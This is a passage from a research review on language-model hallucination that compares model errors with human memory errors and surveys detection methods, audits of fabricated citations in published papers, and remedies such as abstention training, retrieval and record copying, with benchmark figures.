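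The rate of 58.3% is 14 of the 24 lures. One lure fewer would have given 54.2%, so the close match with the human figure of 55% depends on very few words. The human figure also measures how often students wrote down a lure they had not been shown, whereas accepting words above a threshold is more like a recognition test, in which people make the error more often. Ray Barman and colleagues insist that their results "are not an analogy". They show that any memory that accepted whatever seemed similar enough would make this kind of error, but they do not show that people or chatbots remember in this way.

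None of the three studies tested stored knowledge, the source of most errors in a chatbot's unaided answers. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on the lists and then question it without showing it the lists. For now, the best evidence about stored associations comes from the work on overshadowing and associated errors, which did not use the human task.

### Recombining parts of real memories

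A memory conjunction error combines parts of two real items. For example, someone who has studied the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" may later claim to have seen "blackbird". Language models produce similar-looking errors when they combine parts of real references into one citation or merge the biographies of different people.

Cao and colleagues came close to testing this in a model. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of pairs, each linking a made-up object to a made-up location. Some objects and locations appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. They then asked the model whether particular pairs had been on the list. Half of the test pairs came from the list, and half recombined objects and locations from different pairs.

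| Pairs containing each object or location | Real pairs accepted | Recombined pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

The model therefore became more likely to accept false combinations without becoming worse at recognising true ones. Cao and colleagues also measured its leaning toward each answer:

*a* = log (probability of "old" / probability of "new")

A score of zero means the model favours neither answer. The average for recombined pairs rose from −4.7 to about zero, while the average for real pairs rose from 6.6 to 8.3.

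These scores help to choose between two theories of human memory. In one, called ACT-R, a cue has a limited strength that it divides among the facts connected with it:

strength = *S* − ln(number of connected facts)

Here *S* is the maximum strength. Going from one connected fact to 20 lowers the strength by ln 20, or about 3, so real pairs should become harder to recognise. In global-matching theories, a test item seems more familiar the more closely it matches the contents of memory as a whole, so a false combination gains familiarity from every pair that contains one of its parts. GPT-4.1's results fit global matching better.

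Results from human studies are mixed on this point. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Reder and Ross in which people's acceptance of false combinations rose from 9% to 22% as the number of connected facts rose from one to four, but their recognition of true combinations did not consistently fall. They also cite a study by Wickelgren and Corbett in which both kinds of error increased.

If the same thing happens in stored knowledge, it could help explain chimeric references. A prominent author and a leading journal each appear in many real references, so a false combination might seem familiar. But the pairs in this experiment were in the prompt, and the prompt's length also affected the results. Acceptance of recombined pairs rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% at the end, as the conversation grew.

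### Suggestion and confabulation

Leading questions can change what people remember. Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car at a stop sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned a yield sign instead. Those people were more likely to say later that they had seen a yield sign. Repeated questions can produce memories of whole events. Hyman and Billings asked 66 students about a childhood event that, according to their parents, had never happened. Only two students described any memory of it in the first interview, but 18 did in the second.

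Similarly, ChatGPT first declined Frederick Riehl's request, but described an invented lawsuit after he repeated it. The similarity is limited to the output, because suggestion can leave a person with a lasting false memory, whereas a prompt does not change a model's weights.

Confabulation is a closer match for answers invented to fill a gap. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In 1901, Bonhoeffer separated dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. Kopelman later introduced the terms most researchers now use, "provoked" and "spontaneous" confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains that provoked confabulations are responses to direct questions, while spontaneous ones occur without prompting and are associated with damage to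 the front of the brain.

An invented birthday resembles a provoked confabulation, because the model produces it in answer to a question. Spontaneous confabulation has no good equivalent, since a chatbot's answers normally follow a prompt. The closest match is probably a false detail that nobody asked for, such as those Jung and Gonen found in responses where the model otherwise declined to answer.

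One theory of what causes confabulation holds that confabulations, especially spontaneous ones, are true memories that the patient places at the wrong time. This cannot explain an invented birthday, because a model has no personal past to put in the wrong order. Another theory holds that confabulations, especially provoked ones, result from trying to retrieve information from a deficient memory. This is closer to what happens when a model answers without having stored the fact. But patients who confabulate usually have brain damage or disease, while a model can invent an answer even when it is working as it was trained to.

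### Whether the comparison holds

The main objection to the analogy is that categories of human memory error assume an original experience. Schacter (2021), in an update also titled *The seven sins of memory*, argues that memory errors reveal how people construct their memories. *Defending the narrative self* describes this construction as interpreting and updating a past event in ways that serve present needs. A language model was trained on text about events but has no memory of living through any, so it cannot forget when it first heard of Adam Kalai as a colleague could.

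This objection is strong against terms such as "source amnesia" but weaker against blocking and the Moses illusion. Those errors can affect general knowledge, such as the name of a capital city, and people often cannot say when they learned such facts. Cao and colleagues raise a different difficulty: systems with incompatible mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Research on amnesia offers a better reason to take the comparison seriously. Schacter reports that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which are important for forming memories, make fewer false recognition errors than healthy people on tasks like Roediger and McDermott's. They remember too little of the list to be misled by its theme. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B made fewer associated errors about obscure people than about popular ones. Brain scans also showed similar activity during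 true and false recognition, much as Llama's hidden states for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. In people and models, some errors seem to depend on the processes that produce correct answers.

This applies only to errors that draw on something learned. In most of the human experiments, the wrong answer is something real. "Sleep", for example, is an ordinary word, and the only mistake is thinking it was on the list. The research therefore helps more to explain false claims about real entities than to explain why a model describes a conference that never took place.

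## Which errors are easier to catch, and which do more harm

An invented conference is easier to catch than a wrong birthday because a search for the conference will usually find nothing. Someone who looks up the person will find plenty of pages about them, and may stop there without checking the date.

### Looking it up

One search can show that an entity is fabricated, which also discredits everything else the model wrote about it. That search won't catch a wrong attribute of a real entity. The reader has to compare each detail with a reliable source, so a biography with 20 claims about a real person may need 20 comparisons. Topaz and colleagues found wrong author lists that a search for the paper's title alone would not catch.

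A failed search is weaker evidence of an invented reference than it seems. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for references in bibliographic databases and on the web, and ran it on 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 whose titles it could not match. Sixteen people then spent about a month searching by hand and confirmed only 739 as invalid. Of these, 603 were "ghost" references that they could not trace to any paper, and 136 gave wrong details of a real one.

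If the other 1,791 were all false alarms, the program wrongly flagged fewer than one real reference in a thousand. Even at that low rate, there were about three false alarms for every ghost, because real references outnumbered ghosts by more than 3,000 to one. A failed search is much stronger evidence of invention when the reference comes from a chatbot. In Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models, those released in 2026 invented about a third of their references. With that many inventions and the same rate of false alarms, nearly every reference that failed the search would be invented.

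A quick search can miss a real paper or seem to confirm one that doesn't exist, and Xu and colleagues describe cases of both. A reference to a 2019 paper called "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" matched nothing, but the paper exists under a much longer title. Another reference, to a paper on detecting tampered hardware with thermal maps, appears in Google Scholar, but only because other papers cite it. The researchers found no such paper in the journal's archives.

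### Reading without checking

Most people don't look things up, so it matters how well they can judge an answer by reading it. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 54 general questions in three ways: truthfully, with a subtle falsehood and with a gross falsehood. In one case, the subtle version changed "white" to "pale violet hue", while the gross version changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

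The researchers recruited 419 people in the United States, who each rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A rating of 4 or 5 counted as correct for a true answer, and a 1 or 2 counted as correct for a false one, so random ratings would be correct 40% of the time.

| Answer | Average rating | Judged correctly | Liked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 15% |
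| Subtly false | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 12% |
| Grossly false | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 11% |

People did worse than chance on the subtle falsehoods, which suggests that they tended to believe an answer unless something looked wrong. Half of the participants saw a warning that answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised detection from 25% to 32% for subtle falsehoods and from 48% to 57% for gross ones, without making people trust true answers less. It had no significant effect on what they liked or shared.

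This result doesn't show that inventions are easier to spot than wrong details, because the two false versions differed in how outrageous they were, and both could be about something real. The fabricated references that models produce are seldom outrageous. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers false, the most common reasons were unverifiable claims, logical errors and a lack of common sense. Checking for the last two would rarely expose a plausible journal article that nobody wrote, or a birthday that is wrong by three months. An unaided reader probably has similar trouble spotting both kinds of error.

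### Asking the same question several times

Software can look for a sign that a single answer doesn't contain, which is whether the model would give the same answer again. The best-known method is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. In its simplest version, the score is:

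semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a program asks a model where two people were born, the little-known Brenda Johnston and Barack Obama:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston: Portland 5 times, Seattle 3, Boston 2 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Obama: Honolulu 10 times (right) | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
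| Obama: Chicago 10 times (wrong) | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The method flags the guesses about Johnston but gives the same score to the right and wrong answers about Obama. Farquhar and colleagues say it is not meant for errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text. For the same reason, the method has difficulty with the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied and the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

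Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It averaged 0.79 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69, because it counts two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. Grouping by meaning can also fail. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

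Semantic entropy does not depend on whether the thing described exists. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score ln 3, or 1.10, and so would the three invented titles for his dissertation. ChatGPT did not repeat its accusation against Mark Walters the next day, so asking again might well have exposed the error. The method separates arbitrary answers from stable ones, a distinction more closely related to what the model has stored.

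### Looking for errors in the hidden states

If a model repeats an error consistently, its hidden states might still reveal that something is wrong. The evidence for this has become weaker, or at least narrower, over the past two years.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, used 50 questions with known answers to calculate the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then used this difference to judge answers to new questions. They tried this with 12 models of up to 14.8 billion weights on three tests of knowledge. In all 36 combinations of model and test, the method was less accurate than the best measure based on the model's own output, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points.

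The result depends on the output measure used for comparison, though. The direction beat a weaker measure, called cloze scoring, in 34 of the 36 combinations. A researcher who compared hidden states only with that measure would have concluded that they held knowledge missing from the model's outputs. Gekhman and colleagues reached that conclusion in *Inside-Out*, using different questions and a different kind of score, and the two results are not easy to reconcile.

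The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' results was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. There the direction beat the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Semantic entropy, which relies on asking the same question repeatedly, misses this kind of error, so hidden states may be most useful here. But the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5 14B, and the researchers think the outputs of larger models come to match what the hidden states contain. The direction that worked on TruthfulQA was also almost unrelated to those that worked on the other tests, so anyone using such a detector would have to know which kind of error they were looking for.

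Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses the prompt, the text of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. One of their tasks, which involves fabricated entities, required two small models to recall the catalogue numbers of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. An answer counted as an error if it contained a number that was not in the catalogue. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

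| Error and model | Everything except hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Invented number, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Wrong choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Wrong choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Detectors caught the invented numbers much more reliably than the wrong choices, and hidden states added almost nothing to detection of the inventions. The task was a little too easy for this to be strong evidence that fabricated entities are easier to detect. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the numbers in the answer scored 0.983. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which ones were invented. Li and colleagues say that their data cannot show how well it would do on numbers it had not seen. Anyone who has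 the catalogue can check a number directly, without a classifier.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by applying the same detector, trained on trivia questions, to both kinds of error. The detector used fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the small units inside each layer. Across six models, it classified 70–84% of trivia answers correctly. On questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap", its accuracy ranged from 43%, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 97%, and was higher than on trivia for four of the models. For one Mistral model, a detector built from randomly chosen neurons reached 81% on these questions, compared with 91% for the selected neurons, so much of that success did not depend on which neurons were used. The signs that a model is inventing something seem to be strong in some models and absent in others.

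Plausible errors are hard for these detectors to catch, as they are for people. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an influential experiment in which a classifier judged simple statements, some as absurd as the claim that zebras move by flying. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right 83% of the time. They then tested the same kind of classifier on the model's own answers to trivia questions, choosing questions that the model got right about half the time. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

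Other results are more favourable to using hidden states. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a simple model trained on a language model's hidden states often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model's written answers. *CLOSE* (2026) tested models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Hidden states helped separate real objects from invented ones among mentions that a model had affirmed with similar confidence. However, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to an output-based detector made it worse.

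Kazei gives a reason to expect mixed results. A model's own computation determines whether it answers or declines, so its hidden states must contain that information. They need not represent whether the answer is true, because that depends on the world. In the tests of Qwen3 1.7B, using hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over predictions based on the question alone.

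### Fabrications that nobody checked

One search can expose a fabricated reference, but only if somebody runs it. Topaz also led an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, all on the paper's narrow subject and all credited to real urologists.

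These counts are probably too low. The researchers estimated that 91% of the references their program flagged as fabricated really were, but they did not measure how many it missed. They also excluded references without a PubMed number, according to Practical Neurology. They could not establish what caused the fabrications. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear, but businesses that sell fraudulent papers may have contributed.

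Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of the 56,381 computer science papers they checked. The yearly share was between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. People were evidently publishing untraceable references before chatbots were common, so only part of the 2025 figure can be due to AI.

Their survey of 94 researchers helps explain why the fake references go uncaught. About 41% said they copied reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Editors can miss these errors too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial, co-written by a journal's own editors, in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors.

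Publishers usually don't correct papers that contain fabricated references. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Other papers had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some had appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors rely on to write treatment guidelines.

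### Which kind does more harm

The harm that one error does and the harm that a whole class of errors does can point in opposite directions. Roughly:

total harm = number of errors × share that nobody catches × average harm of an uncaught error

The argument that subtle distortions do more harm is that they are more common and harder to catch. In the study of ChatGPT-5 and orthopaedic guidelines, models invented about 7% of references, but fewer than half of all references were entirely correct, so real papers with wrong details outnumbered inventions by about six to one. A search for the title still finds the real paper, so it can miss the wrong details. Suppose a report contains 20 invented references and 120 real ones with a mistake, and a quick check catches 90% of the inventions and 10% of the mistakes. The check misses two inventions and 108 mistakes, so the remaining inventions would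 do more total harm only if each did more than 54 times as much harm as a mistake.

The main argument that inventions do more harm comes from references, and it is a good one when a reference is the only support for a claim. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, in 16 papers. The error may have started with a website's "cite" button, and it spread because nobody noticed it. But a reader who follows the reference can still find the right paper, so the error does almost no harm. A reader who follows an invented reference finds no study, and a medical claim that relied on it may have no evidence behind it.

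The argument does not extend to every false claim about something real. If a model reports that a real drug trial found a treatment safe when it found the opposite, it misleads the reader about the evidence as badly as an invented trial would. The error may even do more damage because part of it is true, so looking up the trial will seem to confirm the claim. Likewise, falsely accusing someone of a real crime is not obviously less harmful than accusing them of one that never happened. The harm from an error depends more on what the reader will do with it than on whether the entity exists.

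An invention can also do some good once somebody finds it, because a judge who discovers one non-existent case has reason to check the others, while a wrong date gives no such reason. But searching for things that don't exist takes time, as Xu and colleagues' month of work shows.

Subtle errors about real things probably do more harm in total than inventions, because they are common and few people catch them, but a single invented source is usually worse than a single error about a real one. There is little direct evidence for either judgement. The large audits count inventions because a program can find them easily, and nobody has counted distorted findings on the same scale, so a high count of fabricated references does not show that they are the larger problem.

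An experiment could answer part of this question. Researchers could insert either an invented trial or a false result for a real one into medical summaries, matching the two kinds of error for plausibility and for how much they should affect treatment. Doctors with a search engine would use the summaries to choose treatments, and the researchers would record those choices, which errors the doctors caught and how long that took. To estimate total harm, the researchers would also need to know how often each error occurs, which would require checking every claim in a random sample of real AI-assisted documents, including claims about real sources.

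## Which remedy works on which error

Each of the four kinds of error in the first table suggests a different repair. Researchers have tested many repairs, but they usually count right and wrong answers without establishing what caused the errors. In the WACK experiments, which did separate errors by cause, rewording the prompt corrected many errors that a model made despite knowing the answer, but very few that it made because it didn't know.

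### Training a model to abstain

To teach a model to abstain, developers can ask it questions with known answers, replace the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model fails, and fine-tune it on the result. This should help when the model has nothing to recall, either because it never stored the fact or because the thing doesn't exist. When the model has stored the fact but still answers wrongly, this training can at best replace the wrong answer with a refusal.

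In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) tested this method on Llama 3 8B with short questions, such as who directed a television series. The model declined 85.3% of the questions whose answers it did not know, but also 35.5% of those whose answers it did know. Cheang and colleagues found that such training also works much less well on errors that draw on strong associations.

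Developers can instead reward a model for abstaining while it learns by trial and error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and a refusal earns *r*. Answering then earns more on average only if the chance of being right is above *r*, so a small reward should discourage only the guesses least likely to be right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested this on agents that search the web. With *r* at 0.05, an agent trained from scratch ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent probably answers correctly less than one time in 20, so refusing earns more from the start, and an agent that always refuses never learns to search well. Agents that had first learned from examples avoided this collapse. However, larger rewards for refusing made their answers more reliable only by greatly reducing the number of questions they got right.

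Researchers disagree about how precisely rewards can control the balance between accuracy and hallucination. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" controls this balance directly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) cites studies in which different incentives produced models that answered at nearly the same rate. It proposes training the model only to answer well and leaving abstention to a separate program that estimates confidence. An operator could then set a higher confidence threshold for medical questions than for trivia without retraining the model.

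A refusal that explains the problem is also more useful than a bare one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering answerable questions, declining those that lacked necessary information, and correctly identifying what was missing. The model performed about as well on the unanswerable questions as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on the answerable ones. The same approach might teach a model to reply that a conference does not seem to exist, but the unanswerable questions in this study were missing information rather than asking about invented things.

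### How often current models abstain

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Subtracting the net score from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Net score | Wrong |
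|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum (earlier results) | 67% | 43 | 24% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model tested. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved more since November 2025 than these scores suggest.

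Even so, Fable 5.2 often guesses when it doesn't know. At maximum effort, it failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those failures. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. If a model with that rate got half of the questions right, it would answer only 2% of all the questions wrongly. But a model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion weights, had the third-lowest, at 8%.

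Newer models do not always abstain more. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the scoring was the same as in AA-Omniscience, about half of the extra answers must have been wrong. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Better abstention training might prevent such errors, because the model already has some sign that the answer is doubtful.

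These tests don't distinguish ignorance from failed recall, so they can't show how many refusals withheld a fact the model had stored.

### Checking that a source exists

A search can supply a fact that the model never stored, and an empty result can be a sign that what it searched for may not exist. But the model still has to write the answer, and it can invent details while doing so.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the links that ten systems with web search gave as sources. They counted a link as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. Other dead links had once worked, which suggests that the systems found them in an outdated index.

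Rao and colleagues' description of their rates as lower bounds is doubtful, because the archive does not contain every page and a real page that it never saved would count as invented. The rates also cover only systems from 2024 and 2025.

Rao and colleagues then let three models, two of them newer, check their own links with a small program called urlhealth. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 may be too low, because the researchers also report that 1.8% of its final links were probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing links that the program had rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

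Checking whether a link loads can expose an invented page but not a misremembered fact, because a real page may still contradict the claim beside the link. The study did not test whether the pages supported what the models wrote.

### Copying the whole record

A program can copy every detail of a reference from a database, so the model doesn't have to write any of them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with 104 computer science papers and vague requests such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper and produce a full reference in one of three ways.

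| Result | Web search | Database search, model writes the reference | Database search, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying the record removed every error of this kind, whether or not the model had stored the right name. Copying hardly affected how often the model chose the wrong paper, because it only ensures that the output matches the chosen record. Szeider attributes most of these wrong choices to requests that fit several papers, which a model could resolve by asking the user.

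Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used clearer requests. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for references in BibTeX, a standard format. The models could search the web, but only 50.9% of their references were entirely correct. Even this scoring was lenient, because the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname was right. When every surname had to be right, the accuracy of that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

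The models got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on stored knowledge even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but new papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although all of them appeared after its training data ended.

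A program called clibib then fetched the official record for each paper, and the model revised its reference to match. This raised the share of entirely correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search the web, call clibib and write the reference in a single process, that error rate was 4.8%.

The comparison gives the separate revision step an advantage, because the researchers' program looked up each paper using the identifier in their own dataset. In the single process, the models had to find the identifier themselves, and they corrected about half of the missing or partly correct details but only 18% of the fabricated ones and 15% of those taken from a different paper. The researchers had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers, which may have made the tool look more accurate than it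 is.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning should help most when a model gets a fact wrong despite having stored it. In the WikiProfile tests, reasoning did correct errors about stored facts more often than errors about facts the models had not stored.

More reasoning seems to help less when a model already does a lot of it. When Fable 5.2's effort rose from high to maximum, its right answers increased by two percentage points and its wrong ones fell by about one. An earlier comparison by Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. These results show no sign that extra effort causes much more guessing. But the questions all have answers, so they don't test whether a model that reasons for longer about an invented conference will realize it doesn't exist or add more invented details.

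*Abstain-R1* warns that the training used to improve reasoning can encourage models to guess when a question lacks information. *Thinking to Recall* found that models were less accurate when they invented facts while reasoning. Rao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search, but 13.3% as a "deep research" agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. They suggest that the agent may have blended parts of real addresses into new ones. However, the two systems also searched differently, and OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its links. These results show that a longer process can add inventions, but they don't show that reasoning caused them.

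### Learning a skill without learning to guess

Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't learned may train it to guess, for instance by producing a plausible birth year for any name. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this with Prereq-Tune, a method that teaches the facts before the writing.

The method uses LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove:

1. GPT-4 writes biographies of invented people, and a program breaks them into separate facts.
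2. The researchers train a "knowledge" LoRA on those facts.
3. They freeze it, attach a second "skill" LoRA, and train only the second one to write biographies of the same people.
4. They remove the knowledge LoRA and use the skill LoRA with the original model.

During the third step, the model already has every fact it needs, so training doesn't reward guessing. To make the model rely on stored facts, the researchers also train several knowledge LoRAs with different facts about the same person. One might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The skill LoRA has to make the model write a biography that matches whichever knowledge LoRA is attached. The people must be invented, because the model might already have learned a real person's birthplace in earlier training.

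The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B with real people, medical topics and short questions. For the short questions they used a simpler version, trained on a mixture of invented and real data.

| Training | Statements right, biographies | Statements per biography | Statements right, medical summaries | Short questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
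| Ordinary, only subjects the model knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary, invented data | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The same kind of invented data that damaged the model in ordinary training improved it when the model learned the facts first. Prereq-Tune produced shorter biographies than ordinary training on real data did. Both methods' biographies contained about seven true statements, but Prereq-Tune's had roughly nine false ones instead of 14. The method also did best among models that wrote biographies of similar length, so shorter text doesn't explain the whole gain.

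For biographies, a much simpler method achieved about two-thirds of the improvement by leaving out people the model did not know. The gain on short questions was only 1.5 percentage points.

Another test supports the explanation more directly. The researchers taught one knowledge LoRA that Mira Telka, an invented person, was an astrophysicist and another that Telka was an architect, and did the same for other invented people. The model gave the answer that matched the attached LoRA about 95% of the time, although the skill LoRA was never trained on these people. The skill LoRA had therefore learned to use whatever facts were available. The researchers also taught it to say "I don't know", but this reduced how often the model mistakenly refused known questions only from 35.5% to 33.6%.

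### More data and larger models

If a model never stored a fact, training on more text or building a larger model might supply it. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4 led its accuracy ranking because xAI had increased the model's size and the computing power used to train it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because developers seldom change only one of these at a time. The experiments with invented people suggest that repeating a fact in varied wording matters more than adding storage capacity.

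More knowledge also doesn't make a model better at recognising when it lacks an answer. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. In the earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors simply because it can answer more questions correctly, while still inventing answers to the rest.

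### Choosing a remedy without a diagnosis

One objection is that a system in use cannot detect which kind of error it has made. WACK and the other tests of whether a model has stored a fact compare the model's answers with the right one. They cannot be used when the right answer is unknown, which is when a chatbot needs a remedy.

The objection is correct about storage, but a system does not always need to know what the model has stored. If it copies an author list from a reliable database, the list will be right whether the model had forgotten the names or never learned them. The lookup also helps check whether the reference exists, because a missing record is a reason to doubt it. So a system can look for a record first and copy from it if there is one. If there is none, it can reason further, ask the question in several ways, and abstain if the answers disagree.

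The last step is the weakest because a model can repeat a false association consistently. A separate confidence estimate would have the same problem if it relied on agreement between answers. The objection therefore matters most for questions that no reliable source covers.

Developers can make more use of the distinction, because they can test a model on questions with known answers before releasing it. If most of its errors on a subject are failures of recall, developers can let it reason more. If most come from ignorance, a search tool or new training data would help more.

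### The remedies compared

Few experiments separate inventions a model could have ruled out from those it could not, so the table combines them. "Argued" means the entry is inferred from how the remedy works and has not been tested directly.

| Remedy | Real thing, fact stored | Real thing, fact not stored | Thing that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Measured: corrects 9–51% of errors | Measured: corrects about 1–3% | Measured: models accept fewer inventions when asked directly whether they exist |
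| CoDA, which weakens the common answer | Measured: helps when a common fact hides a rarer one | Argued: no help | Argued: no help |
| Training to abstain | Measured: model declines about a third of questions it knows | Measured: model declines about 85% | Argued: helps |
| Web search | Argued: helps | Measured: about a third of details on recent papers still wrong or missing | Measured: 3–13% of links still invented |
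| Copying database records | Measured for both together: no false details, but wrong papers remain | Same measurement | Argued: a missing record exposes an invention |
| Reasoning | Measured: recovers 40–65% of unrecalled facts | Measured: recovers under 20% | Argued: may expose an invention or elaborate it |
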